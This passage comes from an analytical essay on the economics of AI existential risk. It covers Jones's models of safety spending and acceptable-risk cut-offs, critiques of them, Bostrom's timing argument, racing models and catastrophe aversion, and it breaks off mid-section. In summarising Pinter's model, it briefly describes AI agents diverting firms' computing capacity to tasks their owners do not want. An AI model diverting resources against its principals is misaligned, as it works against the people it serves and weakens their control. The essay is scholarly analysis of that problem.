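In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, T is ten years and γ is 2. Spending an entire year's GDP would thus lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones values a life at $10 million today and $7.5 million at the end of the decade, when a typical 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40. He discounts at 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending satisfies

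s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending, δ is the remaining risk and v is the discounted value of life in years of consumption. Using numbers he considers low, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

The full baseline solution is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives optimal spending from 5.9% of GDP, when spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, when the country also values a future generation as large as the present one. Jones also runs 10 million simulations with δ₀ from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and T from 5 to 20 years. Average optimal spending is 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is low and spending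 does little to reduce it. If δ₀ can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

The baseline result is inconsistent with its own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and reduces risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones's discounted value of life is about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of consumption. The model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing, so the programme costs about four times what it is worth.

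The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model calculates the fall in risk from all ten years of spending but counts only one year of lost consumption as the cost. Counting all ten years reduces the best level of spending in the baseline case to zero, because even the first dollar returns only about 42 cents. Spending becomes worthwhile when δ₀ exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the median estimates in the expert survey that Jones cites, the best level in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. The corrected model gives the 15.8% figure when δ₀ is 10%.

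So very large spending is justified only if the risk is higher than Jones assumes or the spending is more effective. The first few billion dollars could plausibly be more effective. Nobody has evidence about what spending a whole year's GDP would do to AI risk, and a function fitted to a guess at that scale is weak evidence about a research budget a thousand times smaller. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, straightforward to justify. To be worthwhile, spending that much every year for ten years would have to lower the risk to Americans by about 0.04 percentage points. Under his baseline function, it would lower the risk by about 0.01 points. Removing a twentieth of a 1% risk would be enough, and many people who work on AI safety would expect at least that from $1 trillion.

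### Two economists' comments on the model

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions Jones's value of 2 for the curvature, γ. He infers γ from how fast the VSL rises with income. A higher γ means the benefit of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, so rich people will give up more consumption for safety. Studies find that a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by 0.5% to 1%, which on his formula implies a γ between about 0.3 and 0.8. If the VSL stays at $10 million, a lower γ increases the share of consumption people would give up. With γ = 0.5, they would give up 99% of one year's consumption to remove a 1% risk, instead of 64%.

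Lashkari also doubts that a country can choose its safety spending separately from its AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies build AI or how fast they build it. If so, the cost of safety includes the benefits of AI that the country gives up, and Jones's model leaves out this part of the cost. In the model, the country also decides only once, whereas in reality it would learn about the risk and adjust over time.

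Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares the recommended sums with what governments spend on asteroids. She puts American spending at a generous $3 billion and guesses that it halved the risk of a devastating impact, reducing the risk to each of 340 million people by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That is about $0.75 million per statistical life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. The correction for large risks cannot explain the gap, because this reduction is far too small for budgets to limit what people would pay. Chevalier suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may be unable to judge such small probabilities. Countries can also free-ride on each other's spending. Low government spending is therefore weak evidence of low WTP, especially as only 9% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid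 defence.

### What a planner would pay to avoid extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up, every year and forever, to turn a risky AI future into a safe one. They have no mitigation function, so their figures are ceilings and not recommended budgets. With log utility, a 3% discount rate and AI that raises growth to 30% a year, the planner would give up:

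- 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction
- 94% if there is also a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later
- 25% if both chances are 1%

For immediate extinction, their definitions reduce to the log formula. The share of consumption given up is 1 − exp(−p × (ln C₀ + g/ρ)), where p is the chance of extinction, C₀ is today's consumption relative to the level at which life is no better than death, g is growth and ρ is the discount rate. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, g/ρ is 10. Such fast growth also makes giving up 87.5% of consumption less extreme than it sounds, because it puts someone only about seven years behind where they would have been.

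The 87.5% figure implies that C₀ is about 47,000, which means that life for an American is no better than death when consumption is roughly one dollar a year. With log utility, this choice distorts the result only to a limited extent. It makes a year of life worth about 10.8 years of consumption, compared with about 4.5 if a life valued at $10 million has 40 years left. Using 4.5 lowers the planner's sacrifice from 87.5% to about 77%.

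The problem is severe when curvature is higher. At γ = 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner prefer, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $24 million, far more than any wage study estimates. They find that the planner would then build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. If a year of life is instead valued at 4.5 years of consumption and nothing else changes, that limit rises to about 20%. Their conclusion that a planner with γ above 1 would pay almost everything to avoid extinction rests on the same assumption, so an analyst should not use it without recalibrating the value of life.

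### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In the cases so far, the value of removing a risk is large but finite. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that it could be infinite. He presented this argument as a "dismal theorem" in his article *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

It concerns the value of moving one dollar from today to an uncertain future. That dollar is worth most in the futures where people are poorest, so its expected value depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the outcomes get worse. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that consumption halves, a 1-in-200 chance that it falls to a quarter, a 1-in-400 chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. With γ = 2, a dollar is worth 4 times as much as today in the first case, 16 times in the second and 64 times in the third. Multiplying these values by their probabilities gives 0.04,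 0.08 and 0.16. Each worse outcome adds twice as much as the one before, so the total has no limit.

A distribution whose probabilities fall this slowly has a fat tail. Weitzman showed that fat tails arise when people must learn how variable the future is from limited data. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, not knowing its width leaves enough probability on the extremes to create a fat tail. It then seems that society should give up any amount today to have slightly more in the worst futures.

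Critics have accepted the mathematics but disputed its implications. William Nordhaus pointed out that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck showed that WTP is finite if the value of an extra dollar has a limit, and that it can then be higher with a thin tail than with a fat one. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange noted that even if the first dollar transferred has infinite value, society need not transfer every dollar. Each dollar given up makes the present poorer, so the best transfer is still finite.

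Weitzman put a floor under consumption and tied it to the value of a statistical life, so his result becomes infinite only as the floor approaches zero. The result depends heavily on where the floor is set. In the example above, stopping after six halvings gives a total of about 2.5, and stopping after ten gives about 41. An analyst who models an AI disaster as a collapse in living standards has to choose such a floor and should show results for several. An analyst who models it as extinction, as Jones does, avoids the infinity by giving death a fixed loss of utility, and the result then depends on the size of that loss.

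## Weighing the gains from AI against a chance of catastrophe

A constant value can also mislead analysts about the benefits of AI. Marginal utility diminishes as consumption rises, so counting all the extra consumption from AI at today's value per dollar overstates both the gains and the risk worth taking to get them.

Suppose an AI system would permanently multiply everyone's consumption, but might kill everyone first. Call the highest chance of extinction at which going ahead still beats not going ahead the cut-off. If being dead has a utility of zero, then

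cut-off = 1 − u(consumption today) ÷ u(consumption with AI)

The analyst also needs a value for being alive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values a year of life at $250,000, about six times its figure of $40,000 for a year's consumption. If today's consumption is 1, today's utility is 6. If every extra dollar is worth the same, doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, which gives a cut-off of 1 − 6/7, or 14%. The table repeats the calculation for larger gains and more curved utility.

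| Consumption rises | Constant value (γ = 0) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 14% | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10-fold | 60% | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 100-fold | 94% | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Without limit | 100% | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Life today scores 6, and no amount of consumption can raise the score above 7, so even unlimited wealth is not worth more than a 1-in-7 chance of death. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is one reason to doubt that log utility holds at such extremes.

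### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In the first version of the model, which Jones published in a journal in 2024, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by g a year and has a chance δ of ending humanity each year. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption then stays constant. Running the AI a little longer gains g and loses δ times the value of a year of life, v, measured in years of consumption. The planner keeps going as long as

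δ × v(c) ≤ g

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the planner stops when v reaches 10. Under log utility, v = 6 + ln c, so consumption must rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction over that time.

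If the annual risk is 2%, the planner never starts under any of these utility functions, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Under log utility, doubling the annual risk to 2% therefore changes the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to accepting none. Jones calls both annual risks "completely made up", so the one-third figure is not an estimate of how much risk society ought to accept.

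The same condition explains why rich and poor people might disagree about AI. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, someone with average consumption would accept an annual risk of up to 1.7%. Someone with half the average would accept 4%, and someone with twice the average only 0.8%.

The second version avoids the invented annual risk by solving for the cut-off. The AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year permanently, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies when it is switched on. The planner discounts future utility at 2% a year, half of it for time preference and half for ordinary mortality. With γ = 2, utility is again 7 − 1/c. A constant 7 a year is worth 7 ÷ 0.02, or 350. The 1/c part shrinks as consumption grows, so its discount rate is 2% plus the growth rate:

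- Without AI: 350 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325
- With AI, if people survive: 350 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7
- Cut-off: 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9%

Multiplying the growth rate by five permanently adds only about 5% to total utility. The next table gives the cut-offs for other cases. Jones reports the results for γ = 1.01 (nearly log utility), 2 and 3. The results for 1.3 and 1.5, values that HM Treasury uses or cites, are calculated with his formula.

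| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.3 | 15% | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited consumption justifies a smaller risk here than in the earlier table because people would also get richer without AI. In slides from July 2025, Jones gives the cut-off as "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, but his results support that only for γ = 3.

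The cut-off depends much more on curvature (γ) than on the value of life, so a single reported cut-off mostly reflects the analyst's choice of γ. With γ = 2, valuing a year of life at 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6 raises the cut-off from 4.9% to 6.3%. Raising γ across HM Treasury's range, from 1 to 1.5, lowers the cut-off from about 35% to 10%.

### Gains in life expectancy

The last column of the table assumes that AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2, the cut-off rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life aren't subject to diminishing returns to consumption, since each one adds nearly the full 7 units of utility. Jones describes longevity and extinction risk as being "in the same units", because dying of cancer and dying in an AI disaster are both deaths to the person concerned. Halving mortality would justify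 a 26% risk even if growth stayed at 2%.

This reversal depends on what would happen to mortality without AI. Jones assumes it would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medical progress would halve it in 30 years anyway, the cut-off falls from 29% to about 15%. An analyst should therefore credit AI only with the years of life it adds or brings forward, and those are hard to forecast.

### Going ahead now, later or never

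Jones's cut-offs are based on a choice between going ahead with AI now and never going ahead. Waiting is usually possible too, and it can be the best option even when going ahead now is better than never going ahead.

In the example with γ = 2, delaying the launch by a year loses about 0.2% of the value of a successful future. If a year of safety work would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth, waiting is worthwhile whenever that chance is above about 1.6%, counting the extra year people would live even if the launch then killed them. A planner facing a 4% risk should therefore prefer launching now to never launching, but should prefer a delay to either. Under log utility, the threshold for waiting is about 6%.

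Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the first version of Jones's model by spreading the risk over time and letting the economy grow at 2% a year when the AI is off. With nearly log utility, 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, these changes reduce the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. Running the AI adds less when the economy would otherwise grow slowly instead of not at all.

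Houlden then adds a six-month pause before the launch of an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk. He supposes that the pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The gain is as high as 3.3% of the value of the future, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%.

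Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause. Where the annual risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, he found optimal pauses of 5 and 13 years in two cases, which would lower the annual risk from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27%, respectively. In many other cases he found that no pause was worthwhile. But on August 14, 2025, he reported that the code had mistakenly searched for local optima instead of global ones. Such a search can settle on no pause because a short pause is worse than none, and miss a longer pause that is better. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in more cases. Houlden left the original table in the post, so readers who cite it as evidence against pausing may be relying on the error.

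### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the longevity argument further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching at once, compared with never launching, raises life expectancy if

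(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The cut-off is 97%.

That figure depends heavily on longevity and discounting. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be 33%. If people discount future years of life at 3%, the cut-off is 44% even with the full 1,400 years, because they give little weight to the later centuries.

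Risk aversion matters less at the values Bostrom uses. His γ measures how quickly the value of further years of life falls. His middle value, 0.26, comes from health economics and by itself lowers the cut-off only from 97% to 93%. Jones's γ applies to consumption instead, so a value from one model can't be used in the other.

Bostrom's main interest is in how long to wait. Suppose safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate r, and let m₀ and m₁ be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

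(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Waiting makes sense only while the fall in AI risk is worth more than the lives lost to ordinary causes. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Life after a successful launch | Discount rate | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 0% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 years | 0% | 19.5 years | 6% |
| 1,400 years | 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
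| 1,400 years, each twice as good | 3% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with γ = 0.26 | 3% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait. If life after the launch is longer but no better than life now, a higher discount rate lengthens the wait, because most of the gain is far away. If that life is twice as good, a 3% rate shortens the wait from 9.2 years to 6.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

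Bostrom also expects safety work to progress fastest after a developer has built a system capable of general human-level work but before it releases the system widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years. If the early tests taught researchers little, a pause at that stage would be worth much less.

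The best launch date also differs from person to person, since an 85-year-old may not live through a ten-year delay that a 20-year-old would almost certainly survive. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

### Who gets the gains and who takes the risk

In Jones's model, everyone gets the same growth. If only a tenth of the population got 10% growth and the rest stayed at 2%, while everyone faced the same chance of death, the cut-off with γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to about 0.5%.

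Some people might even become poorer. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half. In the bad case, the typical household's share of the total halves, which leaves it 25% poorer while the owners of AI firms gain. To insure itself, the household can buy shares in listed AI companies, but founders and early investors hold much of the rest, and some of the firms that will displace it do not exist yet.

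Such a household may prefer to block AI development even when the good case is more likely. Development would still pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the winners could compensate the losers. In Chen's example, the good case has a 70% chance, but a household with γ = 10 would give up 1% of its consumption forever to stop the technology. If the household could buy a share of the private firms, it would let development go ahead.

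AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and he warns in a preface that the proposition about blocking is incorrect unless the model excludes extinction. The numerical example, however, includes a 5% chance of extinction. Without extinction, and ignoring the cost of blocking, a household facing a single jump with these odds would refuse it only if γ were above about 5, well above the usual estimates. If output instead rose tenfold and the bad case halved the household's consumption, the threshold would be about 2.7. The argument is therefore much stronger for severe displacement than for the moderate loss in the example.

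Actual compensation would change the household's answer. In the tenfold case, Chen calculates that a 30% tax on AI owners would leave the household with three and a half times its original consumption, even if the government wasted over a quarter of the money. An analyst could count this benefit if the transfer were already law, but a household has less reason to rely on a promise to share the gains later.

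Private investors can also undertake projects that are bad for society. In an invented example, an AI project earns its owner $1 billion but adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $2 billion. An owner who would bear 1% of the damage expects to lose only $20 million, and so goes ahead with the project.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this problem for a whole economy. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks the owners don't want. More diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm, but each investor takes that chance as given. In a one-sector economy, under certain conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off. The cut lowers the common risk directly and also makes useful work more rewarding to the agents, so they divert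 less.

With two sectors, the result can reverse. In Pinter's example, more AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, AI agents in the software sector do more useful work, and total diversion falls. So a common risk does not by itself show that investment is too high. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers imply that common risk adds little to diversion. This is weak evidence because the answers are opinions, not measurements.

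Competition is another reason not to infer society's valuation from developers' behaviour. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when either developer compares launching first with launching second. Both launch too early, and making the catastrophe worse does not slow them down. Tan finds that sufficient legal liability or an agreement to share the prize could remove the problem.

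The cost cancels out only if holding back would not make catastrophe less likely. If one developer's restraint made the other more careful, both would have a reason to wait. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a more hopeful result for the period before a race begins, when mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. In either case, a company's decision to launch is poor evidence that the risk is worth taking for everyone else.

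### Objections to the cut-offs

Jones assumes a growth rate of 10%, which is bold given that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. How much the growth rate matters depends on γ. With γ = 2, the cut-off is 2.5% if AI raises growth to 4%, and 6.3% if AI raises it to 30%. Under log utility, the cut-off rises from 12.5% to 67% over the same range. People who accept a γ of 2 or more can therefore reach a rough answer without settling the argument about explosive growth, unlike those who prefer log utility.

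Critics can also object that AI risk won't come all at once, because developers release one model after another. Ten releases with a 1% risk each add up to a risk of almost 10%. The natural reply is to apply the cut-off to the whole course of development. This works if the risks simply accumulate, but pausing can change those risks in complicated ways.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of keeping a powerful model from the danger of each step to a stronger one. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard while the laboratory waits, but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later spends less time at the more dangerous stages. A pause that begins later than about 13 months in raises the total, because the model the laboratory has by then is more dangerous to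 keep. Bostrom gives nearly the opposite advice on timing because he expects researchers to learn most from an advanced system. The case for an early pause would also weaken if moving faster made each step disproportionately more dangerous.

Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the cut-off. Jones's planner includes people not yet born, but discounts the future enough that the distant ones hardly matter. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cut-off for unlimited consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction then counts as a larger loss. If AI also halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because all later generations benefit from longer lives. But the 91% falls to about 14% if medicine would halve mortality within 30 years without AI.

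In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves future generations out of his calculation. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing towards superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not defend a concern for existing people alone as the right view overall, only as one part of a more plausible view.

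Counting future people can make the acceptable level of AI risk far lower. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, the only reason not to delay AI is that something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these two dangers and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, while selfish actors should accept more. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts AI risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to about 1%. With the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's formula for existing people puts that level at 19%.

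Jones's planner also has no catastrophe aversion. Jones acknowledges that many people do, and that allowing for it could lower the cut-offs.

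## Whether one large disaster counts for more than many separate deaths

An analyst can express catastrophe aversion with a function v(n), the social cost of an event that kills n people, measured in separate deaths. The usual choice is a power function:

v(n) = n^a

Setting a = 1 gives the constant-value assumption, and a above 1 gives catastrophe aversion. With a below 1, a disaster is less bad than the same number of separate deaths, because each further death adds less than the one before. The average weight on each death in the event is v(n)/n = n^(a−1).

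### Two safeguards

In this invented example, a government can afford only one of two safeguards. Safeguard A prevents 1,000 separate deaths. Safeguard B cuts the chance of an event that kills 10 million people by 8 in 100,000, which prevents 800 deaths on average. A scores 1,000 at every value of a, because v(1) is always 1. B scores 0.00008 × 10,000,000^a.

| a | Weight on each death in the event | Score of B | Better safeguard |
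|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 160 | A |
| 1 | 1.00 | 800 | A |
| 1.014 | 1.25 | 1,000 | Equal |
| 1.1 | 5.0 | 4,000 | B |
| 1.2 | 25 | 20,000 | B |

An analyst who uses constant values chooses A. If the public's true value of a is 1.02, the analyst has ranked the options wrongly, and no survey is precise enough to distinguish 1.02 from 1.

The exponent matters this much because the event is so large. At a = 1.2, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 2.5 separate deaths, compared with 25 when 10 million die. In the earlier example of immediate and staged release, the ranking reversed at a multiplier of about 1.7, which requires an a of only 1.037 when a million people die. Rankings are less sensitive to a when the options differ more in expected deaths. If B prevented 8 deaths on average instead of 800, it would rank higher only if a were above 1.3.

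High values of a give absurd results. With a = 2, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people would be as bad as 64 billion separate deaths, eight times the number of people alive.

Some analysts raise the VSL for catastrophes instead. In 2004, the American judge Richard Posner valued preventing human extinction at $28 million per life, partly to reflect the horror of extinction. That is 2.8 times a VSL of $10 million. A power function with a = 1.044 gives the same multiplier for the 12 billion deaths he assumed.

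### What counts as one event

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring, between two risks with the same expected number of deaths, the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. Their example is the US President and Vice President, who do not fly together. If each flight has a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing, flying together means a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing both. Flying separately means about a 2-in-1,000 chance of losing one and a one-in-a-million chance of losing both. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, but a catastrophe-averse planner puts them on separate planes.

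The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in 1968 that points the other way. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If they split up, exactly one of them dies. If they fly together, there is a 1-in-4 chance that all four die and a 3-in-4 chance that nobody does. Schelling thought they should fly together, because then almost certainly nobody would be left to grieve. The answers in the two examples differ because the country needs one of its two leaders to survive, while the family fears bereavement. The number of deaths can't explain the difference, since both examples compare bunched deaths with scattered ones.

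An analyst who uses v(n) also has to decide where one event ends and the next begins. A pandemic lasts for years, and criminals could use one AI model in hundreds of separate attacks. This choice can determine whether A or B ranks higher. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If v applies to the year's total instead of to each event, then at a = 1.2 each of the 10 million extra deaths counts for only 1.6% more than an ordinary extra death. B's score falls from 20,000 to about 813, and A ranks higher again.

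Applying v to the total makes the value of a safeguard depend, oddly, on how many people die of unrelated causes. Rheinberger and Treich note that many scholars consider this kind of dependence a defect.

### Fairness and the avoidance of catastrophe

The decision theorist Ralph Keeney identified a conflict between catastrophe aversion and fairness. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that a preference for sharing risk equally implies a below 1. A case with two people is enough to see why. If they face independent risks p and q of dying, the expected social cost is

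p + q + pq × (v(2) − 2)

If the total risk, p + q, stays constant but is shared more equally, the product pq rises, because it is largest when p and q are equal. Sharing the risk more equally therefore lowers the social cost only if v(2) is less than 2, that is, if a is below 1.

In the extreme case, one person is certain to die and the other is safe. Splitting the risk gives each a 50% chance of dying, with a 1-in-4 chance that both die and a 1-in-4 chance that neither does. Most people would call the split fairer. A planner with *a* above 1 must prefer the certain death of one person, because both might die under the split.

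This result is less of an obstacle for AI than it looks, because Keeney assumed that individual risks are independent. When risks are linked, a government can have both fairness and a low chance of catastrophe. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, each faces a 50% risk and exactly one dies. If the toss decides whether both live or both die, each still faces a 50% risk. The two arrangements are equally fair before the toss, but only the second can kill both people. An AI disaster that threatens everyone resembles the second, so spending to prevent it need not make the distribution of risk less fair.

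But with shared risks, catastrophe aversion can override what everyone wants. Suppose the shared coin is slightly biased, with a 51% chance that both people live and a 49% chance that both die. Each of them would choose it over the toss that kills exactly one, which gives each a 50% chance of living. A planner with a = 1.2 counts the shared coin as 0.49 × 2^1.2, or 1.13 deaths, and the other toss as 1 death, so the planner chooses the toss that neither person wants. Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids this because it adds up what each person would pay to reduce their own risk.

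The objection is weaker if people care about more than their own survival. They may want some of their family, town or country to survive them, and would then pay extra to prevent a disaster that could kill everyone together. An analyst who counts that extra payment respects their preferences. The dispute is therefore partly about whether catastrophe aversion comes from the public or from the planner, a question that only evidence about the public can settle.

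One argument that a should be at least 1 comes from a debate about a physics experiment. In 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider on Long Island might produce something that destroyed the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) argues that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one death. Under its proposed test, if an experiment certain to kill a given number of people would be unacceptable, so is a risk with that number of expected deaths. A 1-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people is 800 expected deaths, and few would approve an experiment certain to kill 800. The test makes tiny probabilities easier to judge, but it assumes that a is at least 1, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks a is below 1 could consistently reject the 800 certain deaths and accept the risk.

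### Knock-on effects as a reason to weight disasters

By the early 1980s, many risk analysts favoured catastrophe aversion. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued against using any function of the number of deaths, whether the exponent a is above or below 1. One reason they gave was that accidents are signals of future trouble, and the strength of the signal doesn't depend only on the death toll.

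The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, killed nobody, so v(n) is zero for every positive a. Yet it led to stricter regulation and higher costs across the American nuclear industry. By contrast, the public may learn nothing new about how safe coaches are from a crash that kills 40 people.

The natural approach in a cost-benefit analysis is to estimate the knock-on effects directly and add them to the non-fatal harm. Suppose an AI accident kills 10 people and causes governments to shut down similar systems, at a cost of $50 billion. At a VSL of $10 million, the deaths count for $100 million. Setting a at 1.2 raises this to $158 million, which still leaves out almost all of the harm. If the accident exposed a danger that nobody had noticed, some of the $50 billion may buy safety, and the analyst should subtract that benefit.

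Knock-on effects can also make B the better safeguard, even without catastrophe aversion (a = 1). A and B are equally valuable if the event that kills 10 million people would cause another 2.5 million deaths afterwards, for instance because hospitals and food supplies fail. They are also equally valuable if the event would do $25 trillion of other damage, which is less than a year of American GDP. B is better if the further harm would exceed either amount.

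Slovic and his co-authors have the better argument for weighting disasters, because critics can check an estimate of failed hospitals or lost output and replace it if they disagree. They can't do this with an exponent, because it may stand for lost output, grief, dread or all three. An analyst who includes the knock-on effects and also sets the exponent *a* above 1 should explain what the exponent adds, or the analysis will count some harms twice.

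### What people choose when the number killed varies

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of the 19 results in their table, people accepted the more catastrophic option. In three they avoided it, and the other three were mixed. The choices were hypothetical, and few respondents have had to think like a government planner. Most of the scenarios involved fewer than 1,000 deaths.

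Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked the question most directly in a 1995 study of the London Underground. They asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. The single accident was worse according to 20%, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Only 23% would have spent a fixed safety budget on preventing large accidents. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues asked similar questions about traffic safety in Sweden in 2012. The general public preferred to prevent the frequent accidents that each kill one person. Public administrators split evenly, with about 40% on each side and 20% indifferent.

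Answers like these may reflect blame as much as the number of deaths. In a 2010 study by Rheinberger, respondents said a planner should be held responsible for repeated small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. Someone who thinks this way could judge 30 separate accidents worse than one large one because the separate accidents show negligence.

Rheinberger also estimated the exponent from choices between road safety policies and got 0.84. With that exponent, each death in the 10-million-death event counts for about a thirteenth of a separate death, and safeguard B scores only 61. But his scenarios involved one to six deaths a year. Applying his estimate to 10 million deaths extends it by a factor of more than a million, and nobody has shown that the same curve holds over that range.

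The wording of a question can change which option most people choose. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other, there was a 1-in-3 chance that nobody would die and a 2-in-3 chance that all 600 would. 78% chose the gamble when the question described the outcomes as deaths, but 72% chose the certain outcome when it described them as lives saved. When James Druckman later gave people both descriptions together, 43% chose the certain outcome. An analyst could therefore get an exponent above or below 1 from the same disease by choosing the wording.

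Fairness complicates the evidence too. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin gave 53 people a limited supply of serum for 100 islanders, each of whom had a 15% risk of dying without it. Sharing it equally would cut everyone's risk to 10%. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would cut their risk to 5% and leave the southerners at 15%. Both options lead to 10 deaths on average, and all but one respondent chose to share equally. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal sharing makes the number of deaths more variable, but the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 deaths to 3.00. The respondents' choices almost perfectly matched their views on which option was fairer, so they reflect a concern for fairness and provide almost no evidence about a.

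Three results point towards catastrophe aversion:

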